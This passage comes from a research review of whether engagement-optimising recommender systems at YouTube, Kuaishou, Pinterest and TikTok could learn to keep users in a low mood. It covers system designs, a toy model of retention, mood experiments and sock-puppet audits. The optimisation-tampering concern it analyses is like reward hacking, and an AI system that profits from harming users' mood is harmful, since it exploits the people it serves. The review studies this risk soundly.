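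Two systems from 2025 also plan ahead, but over very different periods. *RecoMind* plans to the end of the session. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) extended the horizon at Kuaishou to a viewer's whole relationship with a creator, from the first click to sending gifts. If lonely viewers send more gifts, such a policy could profit from loneliness, but Li, Gao and colleagues did not report how viewers feel.

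*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a simpler method used at Pinterest. Engineers trained the existing ranker to make extra predictions, including how much the user will save, download or screenshot later the same day. The ranker also predicts whether she will open an item and close it within about a second without doing anything else, and it lowers the item's score if that is likely. The engineers gave extra weight in training to items that drew people into new interests. They then adjusted the weights in the ranking formula to improve retention while holding immediate engagement steady.

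| System | State | Reward | Horizon | Plans over time? | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 | Viewing history, past responses, fixed attributes | Engagement | Undisclosed number of days | Yes | More engagement time per session over three weeks |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | Profile, past behaviour, candidate videos | Short gaps between sessions, plus watch time and interactions | About 20 sessions (discount factor 0.95 per session) | Yes | App opens +0.45%, next-day retention +0.053% after 100 days |
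| YouTube, 2024 | User's context, predicted responses, candidate videos | Satisfaction with watches | Discounted future, learned from the past few days' records | Yes | Long-term satisfaction +0.21%, then a further +0.66% |
| RecoMind, 2025 | User's interests, latest items and responses | Weighted sum of predicted responses | One session | Yes | Videos watched for over 10 seconds +15.81% |
| Kuaishou, 2025 | Viewer, creator and their shared history | Clicks, views, follows and gifts | All later contact between the two, discounted | Yes | Higher user satisfaction and platform profit |
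| Pinterest, 2026 | User's history | Immediate responses plus the added signals | Rest of the day | No, adds signals to the ranking | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% (saves, downloads and screenshots signal) |

A recommender can use reinforcement learning without planning ahead. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to make recommendations agree with an existing ranker rather than to maximize long-term reward. Such training does not reward lowering a user's mood now to increase later viewing, unless the existing ranker already favors doing so. Their own music recommender does plan ahead, by maximizing reward summed over a session with a discount factor of 0.9. It earns 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for how much of a track the user plays.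 They tested it only on recorded data.

Pinterest's ranker doesn't plan, but an item's score could rise if the item lowered a user's mood and she saved more later that day as a result. Bringing her back next week wouldn't directly raise the item's score, but engineers judge the ranker's weights partly by retention, so the weights they choose could also favour the item for bringing her back.

The planning systems could in principle learn user tampering if their data contain the effect, but such data are hard to get. *RecoMind* simulates users with the company's existing model of how people respond to the next item given what they have just watched. If people who have just watched sad videos tend to linger on another, the simulated users will too. But the model can't distinguish people whose mood was lowered by the videos from people who chose them because they were already in a low mood. A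 policy could therefore learn to open with sad videos based on a pattern that doesn't hold for someone who arrives in an ordinary mood.

No public evidence shows that a production recommender has learned to keep its users in a low mood. The builders' papers report engagement, retention and satisfaction, but none of them measures mood. It's also impossible to tell from the reported gains how a policy achieved them. Kuaishou's published figures would look the same whether users opened the app more often because they enjoyed it more or because it left them restless. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think it hasn't happened.

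### More minutes, fewer days

Whether a low mood pays depends on how much longer it makes people watch and how many of them it drives away. Suppose a user in her usual mood spends 10 minutes a day on an app and has a 1% chance each day of leaving for good. In a low mood she spends 12 minutes a day and has a 2% chance of leaving. Suppose also that the feed can hold her in either mood. If she spends m minutes a day and leaves with probability q, her expected total over T days is

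m × (1 − (1 − q)^T) / q

Over an unlimited period, this comes to m/q.

| Period | Usual mood | Low mood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 96 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 21 days | 190 minutes | 207 minutes |
| 100 days | 634 minutes | 520 minutes |
| Lifetime | 1,000 minutes | 600 minutes |

In this example, low mood raises a user's daily use from 10 minutes to 12 but doubles the daily chance of leaving from 1% to 2%. Expected total use is higher with low mood for the first 41 days and lower after that. Expected lifetime use is daily minutes divided by the daily chance of leaving, so it falls from 1,000 minutes to 600. At 12 minutes a day, it would exceed 1,000 only if the daily chance of leaving stayed below 1.2%. In general, low mood increases lifetime use only if it raises daily minutes by a larger percentage than it raises the chance of leaving.

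Discounting later days favours low mood. With a daily discount factor of γ, the total becomes m / (1 − γ(1 − q)), which is higher for low mood whenever γ is below about 0.96. At 0.95, the total is 174 minutes with low mood and 168 without it. Kuaishou's published discount factor is 0.95 per session, so a policy that counted only minutes would slightly favour low mood for someone who opens the app once a day. For someone who opens it several times a day, the same factor gives later days even less weight.

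Kuaishou's policy counts return visits as well as immediate engagement. If it counted only whether she came back, the two extra minutes would add nothing, and low mood would score worse over any period longer than a day unless it also made her open the app more often. Cai and colleagues instead gave equal weight to the estimates of return time and immediate engagement. They also divided each absence by its predicted length and capped the result at 3, so a user who stays away for months incurs the same penalty for that absence as one who stays away three times as long as predicted. The cap makes training more stable, but it also makes the penalty for a lasting departure smaller than the company's actual loss.

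The length of a live test matters for the same reason. Suppose a company compares two versions of a feed for three weeks, and one of them lowers moods as in the example. That version gets 9% more total minutes but keeps only 65% of its users, against 81% for the other, so the company would choose it if it judged by minutes and reject it if it judged by how many users remain. YouTube's 2019 test ran for three weeks and Pinterest's home-feed tests generally ran for three or four, while Kuaishou followed its users for more than 100 days.

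Companies sometimes notice a delayed loss in retention. When Pinterest first penalized items that people closed within a second, overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less regular users. The engineers shortened the threshold for those users to half a second, and the trend turned positive. They could fix the problem because it appeared in data they already collected.

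### Unhappy users leave, but perhaps not all of them

In the example, a platform that optimizes for long-term retention keeps its users happy, because unhappy users leave. The same reasoning is the usual reply to worries about harmful feeds, but it depends on people noticing that the app makes them feel worse and acting on it.

The earlier economic model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that harmful content can be profitable for an ad-funded platform when it goes together with more time spent there. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction between rational users, who take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and naive users, who do not. Showing more harmful content increases the time that everyone who joins spends on the platform, but it drives rational users away. A monopoly therefore shows little harmful content if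 most users are rational and a lot if most are naive.

The split between naive and rational users also changes the calculation for mood. Suppose naive users are no more likely to leave in a low mood than before. Each then spends an average of 12/0.01 = 1,200 minutes on the feed before leaving, while a rational user in a low mood spends only 600. Both types spend 1,000 in their usual mood. If the feed has to treat everyone alike, lowering moods increases total time spent only when more than two-thirds of users are naive.

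A personalized feed can treat users differently. In the model by Banchio and colleagues, a platform can't tell which users are naive, so rational users indirectly protect naive ones. A recommender that learned from each person's return visits could weaken this protection. It would gain 200 minutes from every user who stayed while it kept their mood low, even if such users were only one in twenty. Average retention would then not show what happens to them, and might even look healthy.

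Users leaving a platform can also make it worse for those who remain. When the model includes a dominant platform and a rival, rational users may move to the rival. The dominant platform then has mostly naive users left and less reason to limit harmful content, so it shows them more. These results depend on the assumption that harmful content makes people spend more time on a platform, and that assumption needs testing in real feeds.

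### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

The closest field test concerns rude and hostile posts, not sad ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would find toxic. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen.

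Over six weeks, people in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook than the others did (a 9.2% fall) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. With a cleaner feed, they moved some of their time to competitors, the opposite of what we would expect if toxic posts make people unhappy and unhappy users leave.

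People may engage with toxic posts without wanting more of them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. There was no such difference for a post with swearing but no hatred.

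A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that content which lowers mood is good for business. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a similar extension on 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks with most toxic posts hidden, users reported symptoms of anxiety and depression that were 0.15 standard deviations worse than the comparison group's. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness also rose, and the researchers suspect that the filter removed some contact with friends and political allies along with the hostility.

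Together, the two experiments suggest that toxic posts hold attention without, on balance, lowering readers' mood. These posts therefore can't serve as an example of low mood increasing retention. The experiments also provide little evidence about sad videos, which may affect people quite differently from insults.

A much larger experiment shows how hard it is to infer such an incentive from total usage. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, some of whom received randomly selected posts instead of a ranked feed. Users with random feeds saw 27% less toxic content and used the app 35% less. But random selection also stops matching posts to users' other interests, such as football, so most of the drop in usage may be unrelated to toxicity.

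### The sleep reminders

In the first toxicity experiment, the platforms' rankings did not seem to adapt. They kept serving toxic posts to the treated group at the same rate, and the extension kept hiding them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyses a campaign in which the feed did adapt, but in a direction nobody intended.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms worked with 28 celebrities on short clips that told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip. The researchers then compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

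Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use by 2.18%. Only 18% of the group had received a reminder, a clip of under thirty seconds, compared with 2% of the others. The estimated effect on those who received one because of the campaign was therefore much larger, a 93% increase in late-night use. The effect outlasted the campaign, and eight weeks later the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

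According to the researchers, the clips gave the ranking system new information about users' tastes. Some users liked celebrity content but had seen too little of it for the system to detect this. When they responded to the clips, it began to show them more of what such viewers tend to like. Over the following eight weeks, for example, the share of gaming videos in recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treated group than in the other group. The more often a category had previously appeared in celebrity fans' feeds, the more its share grew. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed did not rank, stayed the same.

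This is good evidence that the feed changed, but the researchers saw only its output, so they could only infer the retraining. People also began watching a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching, though they can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more.

A system can do all of this without planning. The researchers say the platform ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted responses, such as viewing time, likes and shares. The reminders were meant to get people to put their phones down, but when people showed interest in them, the ranking system still showed those people more. The study did not measure sleep or mood, so it does not show whether the extra hours made anyone feel worse.

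A platform that tried to help users in a low mood could run into the same problem. If it showed them supportive videos about depression and they watched to the end, the ranking system might record an interest in depression and recommend more videos on the subject, supportive or not. The platform could reduce this risk by excluding responses to the supportive videos from the data used to train the ranking system.

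## Experiments on whether feed ranking changes users' emotions

Unlike the study of the sleep reminders, randomized experiments by other researchers have measured people's emotions after changing what they saw in their feeds. These experiments test whether content affects mood, which is the first link in a sad-content spiral. Some asked people how they felt within moments of seeing a post. Others asked about the past two weeks, and only these questions come close to measuring mood.

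### Facebook's experiment of January 2012

The best-known of these experiments ran for one week on 689,003 Facebook users, who did not know they were taking part (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Software classified a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. It classified 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative.

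One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer of the negative ones. Each time someone loaded the News Feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the person's user ID. Withheld posts remained visible on the friends' own pages. Each group had a control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers counted the positive and negative words they wrote.

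People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000 and 0.6 more positive ones. Three of these four effects were between 0.008 and 0.02 standard deviations. The paper lists the remaining effect as 0.001, but this looks like an error. The test statistic implies about 0.01, and the same calculation reproduces the other three figures.

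The main objection is that the words in people's posts don't reliably measure their mood. Counting single words scores "not happy" as positive. People also adjust what they write to their audience, and someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may keep good news to themselves. Kramer and his co-authors argue that mimicry alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words when they saw fewer negative posts, but tact could. The word counts also missed anyone who felt too low to post. The paper doesn't report whether people who were already low reacted more strongly.

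Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, later published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out, though as a private company it was not required to follow the federal rule on these principles.

### Sadness measured inside the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) asked people about their emotions while they scrolled. Their browser extension rearranged the "For You" feed on X before it appeared on the screen. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight kinds of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or dislike of the other party's supporters. Flagged posts initially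 made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days without changes, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The other inserted flagged posts taken from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants periodically used sliders in the feed to rate how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, from 0 to 100.

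The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports that when users saw fewer hostile posts, sadness was 3.7 points lower and anger 5.1 points lower than in the control group. When users saw more hostile posts, sadness was 4.4 points higher and anger 5.1 points higher. The 95% confidence intervals for sadness were wide, from 0.9 to 6.4 points for the decrease and from 1.0 to 7.8 for the increase. Calm and excitement did not change significantly.

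The two effects on sadness are about the same size, although cutting hostile posts by 91% lowered their share of the feed by roughly 10 percentage points, while raising them by 23% increased it by only about 2.5. If sadness depended on the overall share of hostile posts, the first change should have had about four times the effect of the second. The slider's position may explain the similarity. In the second experiment, it appeared just after the place where the extension inserted a hostile post, and in the first, just after the place where such a post would have been. Both experiments may therefore have measured mainly the reaction to a single post seen moments earlier.

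The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how often they had felt each of 15 emotions on social media over the previous week. The groups did not differ significantly, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. This agrees with Garcia and colleagues' study of forum threads, in which feelings recovered by half in about two minutes. However, the question covered only emotions people connected with social media, so it would have missed a low mood they blamed on something else.

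These experiments are good evidence that posts can briefly make people sadder. They also show that the order of a feed matters, because the first experiment only rearranged posts that X had already chosen. They are much weaker evidence about mood. The effects on sadness are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether people who were already low reacted more. The posts were also hostile rather than sad, and a video about grief might affect people quite differently from an insult.

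### Turning the platform's own ranking on or off

Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and kept the rest of X's ranking the same. Other researchers have compared a platform's entire ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, and they reported feeling angry or sad when they viewed them. The study measured these brief emotional reactions but did not follow people to see whether weeks of such tweets lowered their mood.

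During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. These results don't show how the switch affected mood, because a feed could make people sadder without changing their politics. The project's evidence on emotional state comes from separate experiments in which people stopped using the platforms.

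In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active X users in the US to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and asked about their well-being. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Those who switched reported well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower than those who stayed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, the difference in well-being was 0.01 standard deviations.

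Based on the 95% confidence intervals implied by the published P values, turning the ranking on is unlikely to have lowered average well-being by more than about 0.10 standard deviations, and turning it off is unlikely to have raised it by more than about 0.03. These are fairly tight limits on the average effect of X's ranking as a whole. But they apply to life satisfaction, which is a judgement about one's life and probably steadier than mood. The sample was also too small to compare subgroups reliably, so a larger effect in a few people could have gone unnoticed.

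The content of a feed could influence mood even if the average effect is small. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed contained more posts from political activists and entertainment accounts, and far fewer from news organizations. If political quarrels lower people's mood while more entertainment and less news raise it, the effects could cancel out.

According to Northwestern University (2026), another experiment compared three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one was designed to diversify what people saw. The engagement-based feed increased political content and moral outrage, while the other two gave people a positive experience of the platform. The survey questions, listed in the supplement to *Redesigning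 algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), covered whether people enjoyed Bluesky and what share of its posts they thought were emotional, but again not how people themselves had been feeling.

### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which altered the feeds of desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants had either their usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Two moved up posts that expressed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

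Dislike of the opposing party fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, but well-being did not change detectably. Participants' answers to weekly questions in their feeds did not change detectably either, according to the project's account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The project suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer".

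The main analysis pooled all five alternative rankings, as planned in advance. If some raised people's mood and others lowered it, the pooled result could be close to zero. None of the five was designed to change how much sad content people saw. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring about these rankings, but it can't rule out an effect of a feed that fills up with sad posts.

### When a moment's relief and lasting mood diverge

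The later toxicity experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closer to measuring mood. Participants completed two standard questionnaires about how often they had had symptoms of anxiety and depression over the past two weeks. These symptoms worsened after an extension hid most toxic posts. Among the symptoms of depression, some of the largest increases were in trouble sleeping and in feeling down, depressed or hopeless. After twelve weeks, the average effect was still 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 at six weeks in the same analysis.

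By contrast, people in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues felt less sad in the moment when they saw fewer hostile posts. Both results could be correct. For example, an insult may hurt for a minute, while not knowing what their friends are arguing about may make people lonelier over several weeks. The posts and the participants also differed. Even so, it would be unsafe to estimate a change in mood by multiplying a change in momentary sadness by the number of posts.

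Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also looked at people who already felt low, which few of these experiments did. The estimated harm from hiding toxic posts was 0.05 standard deviations in the quarter of participants with the fewest symptoms at the start and 0.22 in the quarter with the most. When they split the sample in half, the estimates were 0.09 and 0.21. Neither difference was statistically significant, though both are in the direction that would be expected if people in a low mood are more sensitive to changes in their feeds.

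As in the first toxicity experiment, the platforms' rankings did not noticeably adapt, so the experiment tested a change of content under a mostly fixed ranking. A ranking that adapted to users' reactions might have had a larger or smaller effect.

### What quitting a platform can't show

In experiments where people stopped using a platform altogether, they felt slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that people who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for only the first of those weeks. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment, four weeks without Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections improved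 well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

Deactivating Facebook doesn't isolate the effect of its ranking on mood, because the person also loses friends' photos and messages, political arguments and a daily habit, and does something else with the time. If the ranking made people feel worse and contact with friends made them feel better, quitting might change their mood little even though a different ranking would help a great deal. Quitting might also improve mood for reasons unrelated to ranking, such as having fewer people to compare oneself with.

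### How large an effect the loop would need

The minimal mood model gives a rough idea of what these experiments would have to find. Suppose a researcher raises the sad share of someone's feed by 10 percentage points and holds it there until her mood settles. With a as the daily push from a wholly sad feed and r as the share of low mood that lifts each day, her lowness rises by 0.1 × a/r. The loop gain is g × a/r, where g is how strongly a normal feed responds to her mood. The expected change is therefore

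extra lowness = 0.1 × loop gain / g

To compare this with published results, we assume one standard deviation of mood is a fifth of the model's scale. This figure and the values of g are guesses. In her ordinary mood, the feed is 10% sad. It becomes entirely sad at a lowness of 0.9 when g is 1, and at 0.3 when g is 3.

| Loop gain | What the loop does to a lasting drop in mood | Effect needed if g = 1 | Effect needed if g = 3 |
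|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Makes it 1.5 times as large | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.06 |
| 2/3 | Makes it 3 times as large | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Keeps deepening it until the whole feed is sad | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The more strongly a feed responds to mood, the less the content has to affect mood for the feedback loop to matter. With a very responsive feed, an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations would be enough to make a lasting drop in mood 50% larger.

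The extension that hid toxic posts removed nearly 8 percentage points of what people saw, and the estimate of its effect on symptoms had a standard error of about 0.05. A similar experiment that added or removed sad posts would probably detect the larger effect of 0.17, but would usually miss the smaller one of 0.06. None of the experiments described here varied sad content while measuring mood over days or weeks, so they can't be used to estimate a.

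A feedback loop that is strong in only a few people is also hard to detect from averages. Suppose sad posts worsen mood by 0.50 standard deviations in one user in twenty and have no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.025 standard deviations. An experiment comparing final moods would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers could recruit only the sensitive users, about 63 in each group would be enough. Facebook's 2012 experiment was large enough, but it counted emotional words in people's posts instead of asking how they felt.

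### From mood back to engagement

A spiral also requires that a lower mood change what people watch or how long they stay. Kramer wrote afterwards that Facebook had worried before its experiment that friends' negativity might make people avoid the site, as The New York Times reported in *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). Avoiding the site would weaken a spiral, because people would leave as their mood fell.

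The published results don't show whether anyone visited less, but people wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. Because people wrote less in both cases, lower mood probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Emotional posts of either kind may give people more to respond to. Hancock, who co-wrote the paper, planned to study next how expressions of emotion affect liking and commenting, according to *'Emotional contagion' sweeps Facebook* (2014).

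Several of the later experiments recorded both feelings and engagement. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more hostile posts felt sadder in the moment, but they visited X about as often as their control group (1.53 times a day against 1.65). Their time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly either. Stray, Baker and colleagues found that people with altered feeds spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit. Well-being had not changed detectably, so these differences are weak evidence of how low mood affects platform use. The Bluesky experiment could not measure return visits properly because it required participants to log in twice a day.

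Even a clear change in engagement would have been hard to interpret because each of these experiments, like Kelly and Sharot's browsing experiment, changed what people saw. People may stay longer on a feed because its posts are more interesting, whatever their mood. To isolate the effect of mood on engagement, researchers would have to change people's mood outside the feed, such as with music, then show everyone the same videos and time how long they watched each one. None of these experiments did that. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered a laboratory experiment on how people interact with social media content and how this affects their well-being. As described, it also tests the effect of content on feelings rather than the reverse.

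## Audits with automated accounts that have no mood

In experiments with people, it is hard to separate the feed's effects from the person's own influence. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the person with a script. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes this method, called a sock-puppet audit. A program poses as a user and interacts with the platform, while researchers record what the platform recommends. They can't inspect the ranking system, so they infer how it works from its responses.

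On TikTok, a typical script opens a new account and checks whether each video in the feed is about a chosen subject. It lets matching videos play longer or repeat, and swipes past the others. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) begins by describing such an account, a supposed 13-year-old who watches one bleak video after another and "doesn't feel anything".

If a person's feed fills up with sad videos during a bad week, her mood may have changed how she watched. An automated account has no mood, so its script can follow the same rule on the seventh day as on the first. When two sets of accounts start out alike, follow different rules and end up with clearly different feeds, the difference comes from the rules and the ranking system's response to them.

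### Thirty accounts in the first week of 2026

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts from the University of California, Los Angeles, between 1 and 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts made two searches expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half made two searches for support, such as "depression help". A script played seven videos from each search for 10 to 15 seconds each.

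After that, the accounts used only the "For You" feed, at 40 videos a day. The script played each video for about seven seconds while a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged from a screenshot whether it was about mental health. The script then followed one of three rules:

- **Engaged.** Watch mental-health videos for 25 more seconds and skip the rest.
- **Avoidant.** Skip mental-health videos and watch the rest for 25 more seconds.
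- **Passive.** Watch every video for six to eight seconds.

The audit combined two kinds of search with three rules to make six conditions, with five accounts in each. No account liked a video or followed anyone. Across the 8,727 videos the accounts received, the average share about mental health was as follows.

| Viewing rule | After searching for distress | After searching for help |
|---|---|---|
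| Engaged | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Passive | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Avoidant | 12.6% | 10.9% |

All the accounts had similar shares on the first day. The engaged accounts' share then rose for several days, while the others' dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low. The accounts' earlier searches made little difference to the total. They may have affected the mix, since the engaged accounts that had searched for help seemed to get fewer potentially harmful videos, but only one of the paper's two counts shows this. That count gives 18% for help against 27% for distress, while the other gives 43% against 42%.

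These are not percentages of sad videos. The mental-health category also included professional advice and stories of recovery, which might improve a viewer's mood.

The language model also wrongly flagged many videos as being about mental health. A person checked 100 of the videos and found that the model had missed none on the subject, but that only 63% of those it had flagged were about mental health. Over the whole audit it flagged about 25% of videos, so roughly 9% of all videos were false alarms, or 11% of those on other subjects. If the model made such mistakes equally often for every account, a feed with no mental-health videos would still appear to contain 11%, which is about what the avoidant accounts got. The true share would be about 39% for the engaged accounts and 8% for the passive ones. The error therefore doesn't explain the gap between those two groups, but it could explain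 most of the videos still flagged in the avoidant accounts' feeds.

Jamie and colleagues also argue that one day's searches had a lasting effect on the feed, because mental-health videos kept appearing all week even when the script gave them no extra viewing time. This is plausible, and it would mean that a search made on a bad evening could still affect the feed days after the mood had lifted. But every account made the searches, so the audit cannot show how many such videos a new user would get without searching. The weekly averages also include the 14 videos that each account found by searching.

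### Earlier tests, from 2021 to 2025

The Wall Street Journal drew wide attention to this kind of test in July 2021. It ran over 100 automated TikTok accounts with assigned interests, which they signalled only by pausing on or rewatching related videos, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. 9to5Mac reported that after one account, kentucky_96, had gone through 224 videos in about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that the bots' behaviour was not representative of real users. The 93% figure also comes from only one account.

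Two years later, Amnesty International and its technical partners added control groups. They set up 40 accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the US and ran each for just under an hour a day for ten days. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the end, leaving 31. The scripts played a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, such as "sadtiktok". Among US accounts that rewatched only mental-health videos, the share of videos in the feed with such terms peaked at 40–55% between the fifth and eighth days.

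Other accounts rewatched mental-health videos and videos on general subjects such as animals, comedy and travel. Their feeds hardly changed, and at most 1.4% of their videos had mental-health terms. The list of general terms was three times as long as the mental-health list, so mental health was probably a small part of what they rewatched. This result gets less attention than the peaks, but it may be closer to how most people use the app, since someone who feels low may still watch videos on other subjects.

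The test also suggests that a feed can drift back within days once an account stops lingering on mental-health videos. Halfway through, one group of accounts switched to a shorter list of more extreme terms. Videos with those terms hardly ever appeared in most of the US feeds, so these accounts had almost nothing left to rewatch, and their share of mental-health videos fell. However, this group had only five US accounts.

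For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher first ran three French accounts by hand, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health and skipping others. Within 20 minutes, nearly all the videos in the three feeds were about mental health, and up to half were sad. The team then replayed portions of one account's viewing history on new accounts, watching each video for as long as the researcher had. After a 30-minute wait, they collected 201 recommendations for each account without watching or skipping any. This stopped the loop, so the team could measure how the feed responded to a fixed history.

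When sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations. When they made up 7.6% of the history, they made up 16% of the recommendations. Amnesty International describes this as the recommender multiplying sad content. However, these history percentages include the many videos the researcher had skipped. Sad videos were a larger share of what the researcher had chosen to watch, so the recommendations may only have been moving closer to that apparent interest. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the results, told Northeastern Global News that the accounts showed interest only by watching.

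### How fast a feed narrows

The best measurements of the speed of amplification come from harmless topics. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots between June and August 2024. Most ran for about a week and were shown about 3,000 videos. Each bot was programmed with an interest in gaming, food or both. When a language model classified a video as matching that interest, based on its description and hashtags, the bot liked it, rewatched it and followed its creator.

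A statistical test for sudden changes found that matching videos became much more common after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 93 for the double interest and 140 for food. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos and 52% of the food bots' videos matched their interest. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be easier to classify or more plentiful on TikTok. Sad videos could differ from gaming videos in either respect, so a sad feed could form faster or slower than a gaming one.

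In Amnesty International's automated test in 2023, the first peak came after 500 to 2,000 videos, much later than the change in the gaming and food feeds. This is partly because a peak comes later than the first clear rise, but the scripts also gave a weaker signal. They only rewatched videos, and they relied on written terms, although 18% of the videos without those terms were potentially harmful. When researchers ran accounts by hand and could recognize a sad video from its music or captions, the feeds changed within about 20 minutes. A person who lingers on sad videos can also recognize them without hashtags, so the slower figures probably underestimate how fast that person's feed could change.

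### Sad subjects or sadness itself

A person in a low mood might linger on anything sad, such as videos about illness, a break-up or a lost pet, but it isn't clear that a feed can respond to sadness in general. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) ran eight tests on TikTok, each with one account and about 150 videos or more. A script used a classifier to check each video's description and audio transcript against the target, then liked the matches and skipped the rest.

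When an account targeted sad videos on any subject, its feed contained about as many of them as the feed of a control account that only scrolled. When it targeted sad videos about mental health, it received two to three times as many of them as the control. An account that liked only sad cat videos also received about 2.2 times as many sad videos of all kinds as the control. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok's recommender prioritizes subject over sentiment.

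If they are right, a spiral of sad content would need a specific subject, such as loneliness or grief, and general gloom might not be enough to start one. One account per test is too few to establish this, since accounts running the same script can end up with quite different feeds.

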